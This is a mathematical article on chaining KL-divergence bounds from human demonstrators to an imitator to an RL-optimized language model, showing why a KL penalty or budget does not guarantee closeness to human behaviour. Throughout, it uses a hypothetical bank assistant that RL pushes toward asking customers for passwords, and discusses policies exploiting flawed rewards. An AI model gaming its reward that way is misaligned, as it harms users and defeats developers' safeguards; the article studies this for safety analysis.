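# Chaining divergence bounds from human to imitator to optimized policy

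## Three distributions and the two gaps between them

Suppose a probability distribution P is close to Q, and Q is close to R. Chaining these two facts means using them to derive a limit on how far P can be from R. This problem arises in machine learning because developers commonly build language-model assistants in two stages. They first train a model to predict text that people wrote. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring rule gives each reply a number called the reward, and training raises the probability of replies that score well. Scoring rules are imperfect, and optimizing a model hard enough against one tends to produce replies that score well but that nobody wanted. Developers therefore often keep the model from the second stage close to the one from the first, hoping that a model close to a predictor of humans is also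 close to humans.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examined that hope with three distributions:

- τ, the **human distribution**: the probabilities with which the human demonstrators produce each text.
- β, the **imitator**: the model that learned to predict the humans, and near which the later training holds the policy.
- π, the **optimized policy**: what comes out of pursuing reward while staying near β.

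(A policy is a rule for choosing actions or text. Cohen and colleagues call τ the trusted policy, and they trust it only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.)

Suppose an assistant answers a bank's customers in writing. An outcome x is a whole reply. Let A be the event that the reply asks for the customer's online banking password. The bank's human staff never do this, so τ(A) = 0. The imitator learned from a finite set of staff replies and assigns some probability to replies that staff never write. Say β(A) = 0.01, which is probably high for a real system but keeps the arithmetic simple. The reward is based on whether the customer's problem gets solved, and an assistant that has the password can solve many problems, so reinforcement learning will increase π(A).

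### KL divergence

The usual yardstick for the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence from P to Q, KL(P‖Q), is the average, over outcomes x drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A log-ratio of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000.

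Suppose reinforcement learning has raised the password request from 1% of replies to 10%, and lump all other replies together as a single outcome. Then

KL(π‖β) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats.

In the other order, KL(β‖π) is 0.071 nats. The order matters because KL averages over draws from the first distribution, and it matters most where a probability is zero. If Q(x) = 0 and P(x) > 0, then KL(P‖Q) is infinite, while KL(Q‖P) can be tiny.

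Lumping replies into two outcomes never overstates the KL divergence between the full distributions, because merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*.

### What imitation training measures

Imitation training minimizes log loss. For each human reply x in the data the loss is −ln β(x), so a reply to which the model gave 1% costs 4.6 nats and one to which it gave 50% costs 0.69. Now average this over the human distribution, adding and subtracting ln τ(x) inside the average:

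average of −ln β(x) under τ = H(τ) + KL(τ‖β)

H(τ), the entropy, is the average of −ln τ(x). It measures how varied the humans' own replies are and does not depend on the model. So a change to the model that lowers the average log loss lowers KL(τ‖β) by the same amount. Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) both derive the identity, which is standard. The imitation error, ε, is KL(τ‖β) over whole replies.

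Developers observe only the sum, though, and can't isolate ε because nobody knows the entropy of human replies. If the loss on fresh human replies falls by 0.1 nats, ε has fallen by about 0.1 nats, but developers don't know how much remains.

The loss is also much larger for leaving something out than for adding something extra. If staff write a certain kind of reply 5% of the time and the model gives it probability zero, the loss is infinite; *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* derives this from a lower bound on the divergence. If the model gives 1% probability to password requests, which staff never make, the loss rises by only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats per reply, because all other replies share the remaining 99%. Training therefore discourages these requests, but only weakly.

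To limit what the imitator adds, one would want the other order, KL(β‖τ), which is the average of ln β(x) − ln τ(x) over the imitator's own replies. Sampling those replies and computing β(x) is easy, but τ(x) is unknown. Nobody can look up the probability that a bank clerk would write a given paragraph, and counting can't estimate it because almost every paragraph is unique. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) likewise observes that, for experts in general, demonstrations are enough to evaluate KL(expert‖learner), but KL(learner‖expert) can't be calculated without access to the expert's policy.

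More data would not fix this. Suppose the bank has a million staff replies and none asks for a password. That record is consistent with τ(A) = 0, with τ(A) = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and even with τ(A) = 10⁻⁷, at which a million replies would have about a 90% chance of containing no such request. If β(A) = 0.01, the two-outcome KL(β‖τ) is infinite at τ(A) = 0, 2.2 nats at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and 0.11 nats at 10⁻⁷.

Statisticians have proved general versions of this. According to *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016), no estimator converges to the right value for every pair of distributions, even on a finite set of outcomes, because the distribution in the back position can have arbitrarily small probabilities that contribute a lot. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) finds that the worst-case error is infinite even with only two outcomes. *Estimation of KL Divergence*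 gets positive results by assuming a limit on the ratio of the two distributions, but that assumption rules out the problem in the bank's case.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) is an apparent counterexample, because it proves a bound on KL(β‖τ) for behaviour cloning, the plain form of learning from demonstrations. Its imitator mixes the observed frequencies of the expert's actions with a fixed distribution p, and the proof uses a finite upper bound on KL(p‖τ). But KL(p‖τ) is infinite if p gives any probability to something the expert never does, so the bound covers an event like A only if p already excludes it.

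This obstacle is specific to human teachers, since a computer can read off the probabilities when the teacher is another model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes a final training stage that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's own, which amounts to training on KL(learner‖teacher). Even when the teacher is a model, the guarantees in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) need an extra condition that limits how much of the average can come from sequences with a very large divergence.

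### What the KL penalty and the KL budget measure

In the reinforcement learning stage, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

average reward under π − λ · KL(π‖β).

The coefficient λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. (Most papers call this coefficient β, which here is the imitator.) *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that summing over every possible reply is intractable. But because π and β are both models, one can estimate the divergence by drawing replies from π and averaging ln π(x) − ln β(x).

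Lambert also derives a closed form for the policy that maximizes this objective: π(x) is proportional to β(x) · exp(r(x)/λ), where r(x) is the reward. Suppose a password request earns reward 1 and every other reply earns 0. Then the odds of A under π are its odds under β times exp(1/λ). With λ = 0.417, the odds rise elevenfold, which raises the probability of A from 1% to 10%, as above. With λ = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 22,000, and the assistant asks for the password in 99.6% of its replies.

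With a KL budget, the developer requires KL(π‖β) ≤ b over the whole sequence, whatever the reward, instead of penalizing divergence. Cohen and colleagues used a budget in their experiments because they had trouble tuning a constant penalty. Once the agent found a strategy with enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and a penalty large enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning anything. For the bank, a budget of 0.144 nats keeps π(A) at or below 10%. A budget of ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats places no limit on π(A), since always asking for the password gives exactly that divergence.

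Imitation training limits KL(τ‖β), while the penalty and the budget both limit KL(π‖β). Both divergences are measured to the imitator β, and neither compares π with τ directly. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so adding ε and b does not bound the divergence between π and τ.

### Other measures of the same gap

KL is one of several divergences, and whether two bounds combine depends a good deal on which one is used. The table lists the others and their values for the same two outcomes, where π(A) = 0.1 and β(A) = 0.01.

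| Measure | Definition | P = π, Q = β | P = β, Q = π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation distance | largest difference between the probabilities P and Q give to any one event | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| KL(P‖Q) | average under P of ln(P/Q) | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂(P‖Q) | ln Σ P²/Q | 0.598 | 0.086 |
| Chi-squared divergence | average under Q of (P/Q − 1)² | 0.818 | 0.090 |
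| Max-divergence, D_∞(P‖Q) | ln of the largest ratio P/Q | 2.303 | 0.095 |
| Smallest density cap satisfied | smallest C with P(x) ≤ C · Q(x) for every x | 10 | 1.1 |

Total variation is a true distance between 0 and 1, the same in both orders. (van Erven and Harremoës define it as twice this number, so constants differ between papers.) The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σₓ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α).

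The Rényi divergence D_α(π‖β) approaches KL as α goes to 1 and the max-divergence D_∞ as α goes to infinity. It never decreases as α grows, because higher orders give more weight to large ratios of π to β. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + chi-squared). A density cap requires that π give no outcome more than C times its probability under β, which is equivalent to D_∞(π‖β) ≤ ln C.

These measures differ in how they treat rare events. Total variation is 0.09 whether the probability of A rises from 1% to 10% or from 41% to 50%, but the max-divergence is 2.3 nats in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Van Erven and Harremoës show that if π is β restricted to A, the Rényi divergence of every order is −ln β(A), which is 4.6 nats when β(A) is 1%.

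### What a safety guarantee needs

A guarantee relative to humans is an inequality that limits π(A) in terms of τ(A). For the bank, τ(A) is zero, and π(A) should be zero or very close to it.

Suppose the gap between π and τ could be bounded directly. A total variation distance of at most 0.1 gives π(A) ≤ τ(A) + 0.1, so one reply in ten could still ask for a password even if staff never do. Any finite bound on KL(π‖τ) or the max-divergence D_∞(π‖τ) is much better here, since it forces π(A) = 0 whenever τ(A) = 0. But the two differ when staff occasionally ask for a password. If τ(A) is one in a million, a bound of 1 nat on D_∞(π‖τ) keeps π(A) below three in a million, while the same bound on KL(π‖τ) allows about 9.5%. The order of the arguments also matters, because a bound of 1 nat on KL(τ‖π) would let π ask for a password 63% of the time even with τ(A) = 0.

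Nobody has a direct bound of this kind for a model that learned from human text. Training gives ε and b, or their counterparts in the other measures, so the guarantee has to be derived from those.

### The KL penalty in 2025 and 2026

Whether b exists depends on how the developer runs reinforcement learning. For RLHF, where a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward, Lambert describes a KL penalty to a reference model as the most popular form of regularization as of 2026. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model. It can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning, which is no longer simply an imitator, so ε does not describe it.

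Elsewhere the penalty has been shrinking. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models used a controller to adjust the coefficient to reach a target KL, later work settled on a small fixed coefficient, and many recipes that train reasoning against automatically checkable answers now have no KL term. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept a KL term but varied its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none could work better in areas such as mathematics. *GLM-5* removed the term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, set the coefficient to 0.0. It also includes a total variation threshold of 0.1, but this compares the policy as the training software computes it with the same policy as the sampling software computes it, and does not involve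 β.

Lambert explains the shift by arguing that checkable rewards are harder to over-optimize than learned ones, and that in long tasks with many tool calls, the mismatch between training and sampling causes more trouble than drift from the starting model. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, provides some evidence for keeping the penalty. Agents trained without it became much less random, and their offline test scores predicted success on live tasks less well (a correlation of 0.63, against 0.76 across all runs).

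*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the coefficient is zero, the objective does not refer to the base model. Such a run therefore has no second bound, b, to chain. A developer can still estimate KL(π‖β) after training by sampling from π, but the objective did not limit that divergence.

A positive coefficient does not guarantee a small b either. Shah and colleagues show that common implementations follow a biased gradient. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, adds its KL estimate directly to the training loss, and the resulting update does not optimize the intended penalized objective. If the simplest estimator is added to the loss instead, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so the penalty has no effect in expectation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adds a correction for this kind of bias.

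Some methods also change the reference during training. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a basic policy-gradient method with a penalty for diverging from a fixed base model can need exponentially many steps, because good replies can become exponentially rare during training. They instead reset the reference to the latest policy at intervals. This helps optimization, but after a reset the penalty no longer measures distance from the original imitator. If the bank's assistant is trained with λ = 0.417 and the reference is reset after each round, the password request goes from 1% of replies to 10%, then 55%, then 93%. In the last round, the policy's KL divergence is 0.36 nats from that round's reference and 4.0 nats from the original imitator.

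## Two coins: both gaps small, the total unbounded

Adding ε and b fails to bound the total divergence even when there are only two possible outcomes. Bern(p) denotes a coin that gives outcome A with probability p. In the bank example, A is still a reply that asks for the customer's password.

### The proof

Cohen and colleagues state the result as their Proposition 1: for any ε > 0, KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖τ) is infinite. They prove it with one example:

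τ = Bern(0), π = β = Bern(p), where p = min(ε, 1)/2.

So humans never produce A, the imitator produces it with a small probability p, and the optimized policy is identical to the imitator. They leave the three divergences for the reader to check:

- KL(π‖β) = 0, because π and β are the same.
- KL(τ‖β) = −ln(1 − p), because τ puts all its probability on the other outcome. Since p is at most 1/2, −ln(1 − p) ≤ p/(1 − p) ≤ 2p, and 2p = min(ε, 1) ≤ ε.
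- KL(π‖τ) includes the term p · ln(p/0), which is infinite.

Reinforcement learning has changed nothing in this example, so the whole gap comes from the imitator. A tighter KL budget would not help, since KL(π‖τ) is infinite even with a budget of zero.

An infinite KL doesn't measure how bad the policy is, since it would still be infinite if p were 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The bank's staff never ask for a password, while the assistant in the example, with ε = 0.01, asks for one in 0.5% of replies. That rate can rise if both allowances are used up. An imitation error of 0.01 nats permits β(A) = 1.0%, and a KL budget of 0.01 nats then lets the optimized policy raise that to 2.7%, or one reply in 37.

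### Pointing both arrows the same way

One might object that Proposition 1 doesn't test the real triangle inequality, which would go from π to β and then from β to τ:

KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖β) + KL(β‖τ)?

In the example, KL(β‖τ) is infinite, so this inequality holds trivially. Imitation training doesn't limit KL(β‖τ), but suppose a developer somehow knew it was small too.

The inequality still fails for ordinary coins. *Necessary criterion for approximate recoverability* (Sutter and Renner, 2017), a paper on quantum information, uses coins with probabilities 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The divergences for the two steps are 0.131 and 0.144 nats, which add up to 0.275. The divergence from the first coin to the last is 0.549 nats, exactly twice the sum.

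For coins, this happens whenever β(A) lies strictly between τ(A) and π(A). *Approximate Bregman near neighbors in sublinear time* (Abdullah, Moeller and Venkatasubramanian, 2011) proves a reverse triangle inequality for one-dimensional Bregman divergences, which include the KL divergence between two coins. Under this inequality, the two steps add up to at most the total. The bank is in this situation if the imitator asks for passwords more often than the staff do and reinforcement learning raises the rate further.

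The shortfall can be much larger than a factor of two, for example when β(A) is one in a million and both steps are 0.01 nats.

1. For KL(β‖τ) to equal 0.01, ln(β(A)/τ(A)) must be 10,001, because KL(β‖τ) weights this log-ratio by only 10⁻⁶. That puts τ(A) at about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹.
2. For KL(π‖β) to equal 0.01 with π(A) above β(A), π(A) must be 0.001572, which is 1,572 times β(A).
3. Then KL(π‖τ) = 0.001572 · ln(0.001572/τ(A)) + 0.998428 · ln(0.998428) = 15.73 nats, to two decimals.

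The two steps sum to 0.02 nats. If that were a valid bound on KL(π‖τ), π(A) would be at most about two in a million.

The same calculation with other values of β(A), again with 0.01 nats in each step, gives:

| β(A) | τ(A) | π(A) | KL(π‖τ), nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0082 | 0.099 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹ | 0.0016 | 15.7 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴²⁹⁵⁴ | 0.00079 | 7,945 |

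KL(π‖τ) has no upper limit. Let q be β(A), ε′ be KL(β‖τ) and b be the KL budget. If π(A) = b/ln(1/q), then π stays within the budget once q is small enough. The log-ratio ln(β(A)/τ(A)) is at least ε′/q, so KL(π‖τ) is at least about b · ε′/(q · ln(1/q)), which goes to infinity as q goes to zero.

The first row is the most realistic for the bank. Its total is only 0.099 nats, yet the assistant asks for a password nearly half a million times as often as the staff do. Probabilities like 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹ are implausible for a coin, but long texts do have probabilities of this kind. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for short token sequences that a reward model scores highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model they used as a reference.

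### The term that neither bound covers

An identity shows where the extra nats come from. Write E_π for the average over replies drawn from π. Multiplying and dividing by β inside the logarithm gives

KL(π‖τ) = E_π[ln(π/τ)] = E_π[ln(π/β) + ln(β/τ)] = KL(π‖β) + E_π[ln(β/τ)].

With β(A) at one in a million, the two terms are 0.01 and 15.72 nats.

For a given reply, ln(β/τ) is the number of nats by which the imitator overestimates the human log-probability. The last term is therefore the imitator's error averaged over the optimized policy's replies. Imitation training instead averages ln(τ/β) over human replies, and KL(β‖τ), which developers can't measure, averages ln(β/τ) over the imitator's replies. In the example, the average of ln(β/τ) is 0.01 under β and 15.72 under π, because π produces A 1,572 times as often as β does.

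*Multilevel Stein variational gradient descent*, a 2021 paper on statistical computation, derives the same decomposition with KL(β‖τ) written out separately:

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖β) + KL(β‖τ) + (E_π − E_β)[ln(β/τ)].

Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, compares this to the law of cosines, where the last term corrects for the angle at β. When the correction is zero, the two steps add up exactly. This happens if β minimizes KL(β‖τ) over a set of distributions defined by linear equations (say, all those with a given average reply length) and π is in the same set. But imitation training minimizes KL(τ‖β), and Aboussalah notes that the corresponding identity for that order fails in general.

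No training loss measures E_π[ln(β/τ)], because π doesn't exist yet during imitation training and τ(x) is still unknown after reinforcement learning. The term can be negative if π favours replies whose probability the imitator underestimates. But nothing in the objective pushes the term below zero, and reinforcement learning increases it if replies that people never write score well.

We can bound the term by replacing the average with the largest possible value, which gives KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖β) + D_∞(β‖τ). Sutter and Renner prove a quantum version of this inequality, and show that it fails if the max-divergence is replaced by a Rényi divergence of any finite order, unless KL(π‖β) is also given a coefficient larger than 1. The inequality also fails if the max-divergence is used for the first step instead of the second. They give an example with three coins where D_∞(π‖β) = 0.69 and KL(β‖τ) =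 0.30, but KL(π‖τ) = 1.46. For the bank, D_∞(β‖τ) is infinite if the staff never ask for passwords, so the valid inequality gives no finite bound.

Whether the KL budget itself keeps the extra term small depends on the tail of ln(β/τ) under β. Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems, written with rewards in mind, that apply to any numerical quantity X, including ln(β/τ). If X is heavy-tailed under β, meaning that the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, then every KL budget, however small, allows policies with an arbitrarily large average X. If X is light-tailed, a KL budget does limit its average, and the change in the average goes to zero as the budget does.

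The proof of the heavy-tailed case raises the probability that X exceeds t to c/t. This adds about c to the average, and the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows. The example above has the same structure, with t = 10,001 and c = 15.7, so π(A) is 15.7/10,001, or 0.0016.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed. They scored 16,000 sequences from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal, so light-tailed. Producing their high-scoring sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.026. This is decent evidence about the tails of those rewards, but not about the tails of ln(β/τ). Running the same test on ln(β/τ) would require knowing τ.

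The problem appears in training when rewards are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the evaluation reward rose and then collapsed. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting flaws in the training reward while staying relatively close to the reference in KL.

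### Why Gaussians are different

Small steps do give a small total if all three distributions have a suitably restricted shape. Suppose that π, β and τ are Gaussians (bell curves) with the same variance σ² and means μ_π, μ_β and μ_τ. Then

KL(π‖β) = (μ_π − μ_β)²/(2σ²),

and likewise for the other pairs. The square root of KL is the distance between the means divided by a constant, so it obeys the triangle inequality. If both steps are 0.01 nats, the square root of KL(π‖τ) is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and KL(π‖τ) is at most 0.04. That is twice the sum of the steps, and π reaches it when both steps move the mean in the same direction. The order of the arguments makes no difference here, so the developer can use KL(τ‖β) directly.

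Gaussians with different variances, in any number of dimensions, behave almost as well. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, proved a bound that is about 3Δ₁ + 3Δ₂ + 2√(Δ₁Δ₂) for small steps Δ₁ = KL(π‖β) and Δ₂ = KL(β‖τ). For two steps of 0.01, that is about 0.08. In February 2026, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, found the sharp bound:

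KL(π‖τ) ≤ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + ½ · (w(2Δ₁) − 1) · (w(2Δ₂) − 1),

where w(t) is the larger solution of x − ln x = 1 + t. For two steps of 0.01 nats, w(0.02) = 1.214 and the bound is 0.0428. For small steps it is close to Δ₁ + Δ₂ + 2√(Δ₁Δ₂), the same as with equal variances. It grows faster for large steps, and two steps of 1 nat allow 8.14. Some Gaussians attain the bound. For steps of 0.01, the three means coincide, and along one direction the policy has 21% more variance than the imitator, which has 21% more than the humans.

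This bound uses KL(β‖τ), but imitation training controls KL(τ‖β). The difference is small for Gaussians. Another theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows that if KL(τ‖β) is at most 0.01, KL(β‖τ) is at most 0.0115. With this value, the sharp bound gives KL(π‖τ) ≤ 0.046. So if humans, imitator and policy were all Gaussian, a developer could chain an imitation error with a KL budget and the total would stay small. Xiao and colleagues apply their result to a safe reinforcement learning method that had used the older bound to extend a guarantee from one step to several. With two equal steps of ε, the leading term falls from 8ε to 4ε.

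Gaussians avoid the coin problem because a Gaussian can't raise the probability of one rare event without changing the rest of the distribution. Suppose a Gaussian variable has a one-in-a-million probability of landing above some high threshold. Shifting the mean by enough to produce a divergence of 0.01 nats raises that probability to two in a million, and increasing the variance to produce the same divergence raises it to about eight in a million. The coin reached 1,572 in a million at the same divergence.

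A language model is more like the coin. It gives separate probabilities to an enormous number of possible replies, and training can make one kind of reply much more common while barely changing the rest. Transforming the outcomes would not make the theorem apply. An invertible transformation leaves KL unchanged and can turn one continuous distribution into a Gaussian, but the theorem requires the same transformation to make all three distributions Gaussian, and text is discrete.

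A floor on probabilities also works. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that if all three distributions give every outcome a probability of at least m, then KL obeys the triangle inequality up to a constant factor. The paper prints the factor as 1/(2m), which is too small for nearly fair coins, but 1/m works. The result holds because KL behaves like a squared distance as long as probabilities stay away from zero. *A simple D^2-sampling based PTAS for k-means and other Clustering Problems* (2012) proves a similar result, with a factor of 2/μ, for any Bregman divergence that lies between μ times a squared distance and the squared distance itself.

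The factor 1/m is too large to be useful for text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so m is at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ and 1/m is at least 10⁵⁰⁰. A floor would also require the bank's staff to write every possible reply with some positive probability, including those that ask for a password.

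## Converting both gaps to total variation

Total variation distance (TV) obeys the triangle inequality. For any event A, π(A) − τ(A) is the sum of π(A) − β(A) and β(A) − τ(A), so it can't exceed TV(π,β) + TV(β,τ). In the coin example behind Proposition 1, KL(π‖τ) is infinite, but at ε = 0.01 the TV between the policy and the humans is only 0.005. Training gives ε and b in nats, so a developer has to convert both to TV before adding them.

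### Pinsker's inequality

The standard conversion is Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q)/2 )

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a short proof that KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P,Q)². The proof starts with two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The KL divergence from the first to the second equals the integral of (p − x)/(x(1 − x)) as x runs from q to p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the integral is at least 2(p − q)². For distributions P and Q over many outcomes, merging the outcomes into "A" and "not A" for any event A never increases KL, so KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2(P(A) − Q(A))². This holds for every A, including the one with the largest difference, which is TV(P,Q).

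Applying this to both steps and adding gives

TV(π,τ) ≤ √( KL(π‖β)/2 ) + √( KL(τ‖β)/2 ) ≤ √(b/2) + √(ε/2).

Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds for either direction of each KL divergence. It therefore applies even though imitation training limits KL(τ‖β) rather than KL(β‖τ).

If the divergence at each step is 0.02 nats, each term is √0.01 = 0.1 and the total is 0.2. So if the bank's staff never ask for passwords, the assistant asks in at most 20% of its replies. The bound is close to the best possible for events that happen about half the time. For example, three coins with heads probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.0201 nats apart at each step. The first and last differ by 0.2, and the bound is 0.2007.

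The bound is loose for events that people rarely or never produce. If each step has a divergence of 0.01 nats and staff never ask for a password, the formula allows password requests in up to 14% of replies. The earlier calculation, which followed that one event through both steps, gave a maximum of 2.7%.

At a budget of 10 nats, the first term alone is √5 ≈ 2.24. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no information. The same is true whenever b is at least 2 nats, even with a perfect imitator (ε = 0).

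### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

A different inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, stays below 1 for every finite divergence:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)) )

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound becomes tighter than Pinsker's when the KL divergence exceeds about 1.6 nats, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). Below that it is looser, but Canonne shows that it is never looser by more than a factor of √2.

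For one step of 10 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.999977, which leaves only 0.000023 for the imitator's step before the sum reaches 1. The imitation error would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats to fit, or below 10⁻⁹ nats if we use Pinsker's inequality for the small step. So the summed bound is nearly always vacuous at such budgets, even though each term is a nontrivial bound on its own.

Sharper constants barely change this. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves that 1 − TV is at least 0.69 · e^(−KL), which increases the room left at 10 nats from 0.000023 to 0.000031. Canonne also quotes an inequality of Vajda's that gives 0.000033. No conversion could leave more than 0.000045. A policy that always asks for a password is exactly 10 nats from an imitator that asks with probability e^(−10), and their total variation distance is 1 − e^(−10). To fit within even that much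 room, the imitation error would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁹ nats.

The main problem is adding the two worst cases, because they require different imitators. The policy's step produces the most total variation per nat when the imitator gives the policy's replies a probability of a few in 100,000. The imitation step does so when the imitator gives some event a probability near one half and humans give it a slightly different probability. If the two steps together must separate the policy from the humans completely, no imitator is the worst case for both.

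### When the policy must overlap with the humans

How accurate must the imitator be for ε and b together to rule out a policy whose distribution is disjoint from the humans'? Two distributions are disjoint if no outcome has positive probability under both. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows that the probability two distributions share, Σ min(P(x), Q(x)), equals 1 − TV, so they are disjoint exactly when their total variation distance is 1.

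The exact condition follows in a few lines from another measure of overlap, the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC(P,Q) = Σₓ √( P(x) · Q(x) )

The Bhattacharyya coefficient BC(P,Q) is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for disjoint ones. *Cryptographic Distinguishability Measures for Quantum Mechanical States* notes that the coefficient is not a distance, but its arccosine is. To see why, write each distribution as a vector with entries √P(x), which has length 1 because the squares of its entries sum to 1. BC(P,Q) is the inner product of two such vectors, so it is the cosine of the angle between them. Angles between unit vectors are arc lengths on a sphere, which obey the triangle inequality. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) and *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) use the same map, with every vector doubled in length.

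The derivation has four steps.

1. BC(P,Q) is the average under P of √(Q/P), which is the average of exp(½ · ln(Q/P)). The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this is at least exp of the average of ½ · ln(Q/P). Hence BC(P,Q) ≥ e^(−KL(P‖Q)/2).
2. The angle between π and β is therefore at most arccos(e^(−b/2)), and the angle between τ and β is at most arccos(e^(−ε/2)).
3. By the triangle inequality, the angle between π and τ is at most the sum of these two. Disjoint distributions are at 90°, so π and τ must overlap if the sum is less than 90°.
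4. Two angles between 0° and 90° add up to less than 90° exactly when the squares of their cosines add up to more than 1. So π and τ must overlap if

e^(−ε) + e^(−b) > 1.

(The first step is also in Canonne's note. It follows as well from two facts in van Erven and Harremoës, that the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 equals −2 · ln BC and that it never exceeds KL.)

If e^(−b) + e^(−ε) ≤ 1, π and τ can be disjoint, meaning that no reply is possible under both. For example, let A be an event with β(A) = e^(−b) under the imitator β. Let π be β conditioned on A, and let τ be β conditioned on A not occurring. Then KL(π‖β) = −ln β(A) = b, which is the policy's full budget. The imitation error is KL(τ‖β) = −ln(1 − e^(−b)), which is at most ε because e^(−ε) ≤ 1 − e^(−b).

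For the bank, suppose b is 10 nats and the imitator asks for a password in one in 22,026 replies but otherwise matches the staff. Its imitation error is 0.0000454 nats. A policy that asks for a password in every reply is within the budget.

At b = 10, the imitator must be within about 0.000045 nats of the humans over the whole sequence for the two divergence bounds to rule out a policy that never does anything a human would do. For large budgets, this limit on ε is approximately e^(−b). The table compares it with the limit from adding the total variation bounds. Each entry is the imitation error, in nats, below which the method rules out disjoint π and τ.

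| KL budget b | Pinsker for both steps | Bretagnolle–Huber for both steps | Exact limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.043 | 0.46 |
| 2 | none | 0.0049 | 0.15 |
| 5 | none | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0068 |
| 10 | none | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | none | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The angle method gives the exact limit because both of its worst cases occur with the same imitator, the one in the splitting example.

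An imitation error of 0.000045 nats is a very demanding target. Errors add up across tokens, so the average error in a 500-token reply would have to be about 0.00000009 nats per token. A developer also couldn't confirm from the training loss that a model had met the target, because the entropy of human replies is unknown.

Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee much either. Canonne's note also proves that TV² ≤ 1 − BC², so TV(π,τ) is at most the sine of the angle between π and τ. At b = 10 and ε = 0.00001, which is inside the limit, this gives TV(π,τ) ≤ 0.999994. Even a perfect imitator only lowers the bound to 0.999977. The condition helps show when the two numbers guarantee nothing, but a developer who satisfies it is still very far from a safe assistant. For small steps, the sine bound is also looser than Pinsker's. With 0.02 nats in each step, it allows 0.28 instead of 0.2.

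The limit is exact only when both divergences are measured to β, as they are in practice. A developer is unlikely to know whether KL(β‖τ) is finite, but if it is, τ gives positive probability to every reply that β does. A policy with any finite KL budget writes only replies that β might write, so its replies would then overlap with the humans'.

### Rare disasters

Suppose the steps are small enough to give a good bound, say TV(π,τ) ≤ 0.01. If humans cause some disaster one time in a million, the policy may still cause it one time in a hundred, 10,000 times as often.

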